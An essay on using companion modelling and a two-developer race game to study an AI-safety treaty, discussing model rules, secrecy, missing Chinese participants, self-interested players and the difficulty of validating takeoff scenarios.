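The laboratory race by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests rules to start with. A player's previous move did not reliably predict the next one once the researchers controlled for the rival's move and the state of the race. In their evolutionary model, with strong pressure to adopt successful strategies, the most common strategy depended on the maximum risk. At 10% it was to always play unsafe, at 60% to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% to start safe and then copy the rival.

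Fernández Domingos and Han's model predicted that behaviour would differ more at a lower risk, and they rightly made this prediction before adding the 10% version of the experiment to test it. However, they also fitted the model's settings to the experimental data, so its overall agreement with those data isn't a test on unseen runs.

The treaty would provide a harder test for the two-developer game. If players calculate their best move, those who used to rush should become careful once nobody can deploy before round 5. If they copy their rival, two players who both start with 8/2 will keep rushing even though it no longer helps them. The researchers could fit both rules to runs without the treaty, record what each predicts, and then introduce the treaty. If the copying rule predicts play better, a government would need to influence the first move as well as remove the reward for rushing,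 perhaps by getting both companies to announce their safety budgets together.

### Keeping two versions of the model

Suppose one company rejects the coin toss and argues that if two systems are ready at once, customers will choose the more capable one. The regulator disagrees. A facilitator would have to pick one answer, and the players might never learn that the choice mattered. Companion modellers can keep both versions of the rule and compare the results.

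In the company's version, developers still race under the treaty, but they compete on capability instead of time. By round 5, a careful developer has 30 units of capability and 20 of safety. A rival that has moved one unit from safety to capability has 31 and 19, so it is certain to deploy, with a 95% chance of safety. It earns 9.5 points on average instead of 5. The first developer can respond by moving two units, and so on. Each further move raises the mover's average score until the chance of safety has fallen to 10%.

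The group can learn from this without agreeing on the rule. It now knows that the treaty's success depends on what happens when two systems are ready at the same time, and it can look for evidence, such as how often a stronger product has displaced a weaker one launched in the same month. It might also consider a treaty that requires a minimum amount of safety work instead of a minimum wait.

Other disagreements are about values, and evidence can't settle them. A diplomat may say that a safe system built by the other side is worth 3 points, not zero. Under the original rules with no treaty, a developer that accepts this should rush only if it thinks its rival is more than about 64% likely to rush, whereas at zero points the threshold is one in three. Averaging the diplomat's view with a more hostile one would produce a player that holds neither view. Kupusovic and colleagues propose storing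 agents' strategies as separate pieces of code that users can swap, which would make it easy to run the game with either kind of developer.

### Secrecy

Doing this with real participants faces several obstacles. There are workable remedies for secrecy about numbers and for how quickly models become outdated, but only partial remedies for the absence of Chinese participants and the self-interest of those who attend, and none for the lack of a past takeoff.

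Secrecy hindered AI FORA in Estonia, where the project wanted to study an algorithm that estimates how much career support a job-seeker needs. The team had few details of the algorithm and little access to the people who worked with it, so university students played the game in their place. Martha Bicket, who reviews the project's models in Ahrweiler and Gilbert's book, concludes that the exercise had limited value for practice. AI companies and intelligence agencies are likely to share even less information than an unemployment fund.

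But modellers can work out which secrets matter before asking companies for them. With the treaty and the coin toss, caution beats rushing whether a safe system needs 15, 20 or 25 units of safety work, because both developers are equally likely to deploy and the careful one has done twice as much safety work. Modellers can reach that conclusion without any company disclosing the true figure.

Without the treaty, the figure does matter. If 15 units are enough, an 8/2 rusher earns 5.3 points against a careful rival, more than the 5 it would earn by being careful. An outside group with confidential access, like METR at Anthropic, could supply a range for such a number without publishing the documents behind it. State secrets are harder to handle, because an official can't correct a rule about a programme whose existence is classified.

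### Absent Chinese participants

A model built only by Americans and Europeans may leave out what matters most to China. At the first official AI talks between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) adds that China proposed joint research projects. Companion modelling begins with a question that everyone accepts, but these two delegations brought different questions.

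The two-developer model has the same gap, because it leaves out chips. Suppose export controls leave the Chinese developer with 7 units a round instead of 10. To deploy in round 5, it must put 6 of those units into capability each round, which leaves it with only 5 units of safety and a 25% chance of success. It would need eight rounds to reach both the required capability and full safety, and by then its rival would have won. The treaty would therefore no longer remove the Chinese developer's reward for rushing. A Chinese participant would probably have pointed this out early on.

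Such participants can be found in the unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that the American research institute Brookings (2025) and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. It had held 11 rounds by January 2025, with consistent teams on both sides. That continuity would suit companion modelling, which needs the same people to return and see what happened to their objections. Another group of American and Chinese experts with close government ties held talks in Thailand while the officials met in Geneva (DefenseScoop, 2024). Past expert exchanges have even simulated AI-related conflicts, according to China-US Focus. Tsinghua CISS, the university's security centre, says these unofficial contacts have continued despite growing tensions.

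Organisers could ask a standing group like this to build two models, one in each country, and then compare them. Separate workshops helped Hmong farmers in Thailand speak freely, and here they would also show which assumptions each side makes when the other isn't listening. But experts can't commit their governments. On Tarawa, powerful officials who had not attended the workshop later imposed their own decisions, and ministers in Beijing or Washington could do the same.

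Using AI to play the missing side is a weaker remedy. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 test in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run Russia in an invented Arctic crisis. The organisers gave a commercial AI system extra instructions and a weighted model of Russian priorities, institutions and limits on escalation. Attachés can judge whether the AI acts like the Russia they expect, but they may share the organisers' mistakes about Russia. An AI-run China would have the same problem. It could help find gaps in the rules before a joint workshop, but it isn't a substitute for a Chinese participant, who could object to how the instructions portray China.

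### Players who gain from the result

A company that is ahead in capability would benefit from the version of the rule in which the more capable system wins, because it makes the treaty look useless. The company's staff may sincerely believe in the rule, and they may be right. The organisers should record who proposed each rule and what their employer stands to gain from it, then check whether the main conclusion still holds without that rule. If it doesn't, they should look for evidence from someone with no stake in the answer.

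Players can also shape the results through their moves. An official who wants tighter regulation could rush on purpose to make companies look reckless, and a company could play more cautiously than it behaves. Having people with no stake play under the same rules is one way to check for this. A large difference between the two groups' play would be a reason to look more closely, though the officials and companies might also play differently because they know more.

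Swapping roles may help. In the game at Gnith, nobody could play their own occupation. Farmers there had refused to discuss letting herders use the fodder left after the harvest, but according to Badham, the game and the model made it possible to explore the idea. Company staff who play the regulator might similarly discover why it is hard to accept a promise of careful testing without proof. A determined participant could still mislead the group.

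### No past takeoff, and a fast-moving present

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so more workshops can't show whether 20 units of safety work, or any real equivalent, make a superintelligent system safe. The modellers can only test the players' decision rules and drop conclusions that depend on the exact figure. Even for ordinary AI policy, the organisers of the Teesside workshop point to a general lack of data on whether policies work, which leaves little to compare a model with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, also lists validation and updating as open questions.

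Updating the model is at least a practical problem. AI FORA's Catalan team took about seven months to go from starting its model to playing the game. The Estonian model took 20 months from the first mapping workshop to the final version. The German team tried to model the asylum process and later added appeals. Its model became so large that every further change took longer, and it never became a game. An AI race model that took 20 months could describe companies and systems that no longer mattered by the time anyone played it.

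A small model is much easier to keep current. Suppose AI begins to speed up its own development, so that capability work counts double in any round that a developer starts with at least 15 units of capability. A modeller can change one line and rerun the game in minutes. The careful 6/4 developer reaches 30 units in round 4 instead of round 5, with only 16 units of safety. Its chance of success falls from 100% to 80%, although it is as cautious as before. The treaty restores the missing round of safety work. The researchers would still need new runs with people, because players who see a rival's capability jump by 12 or 16 units in one round may not behave as they did when it rose by 6 or 8.
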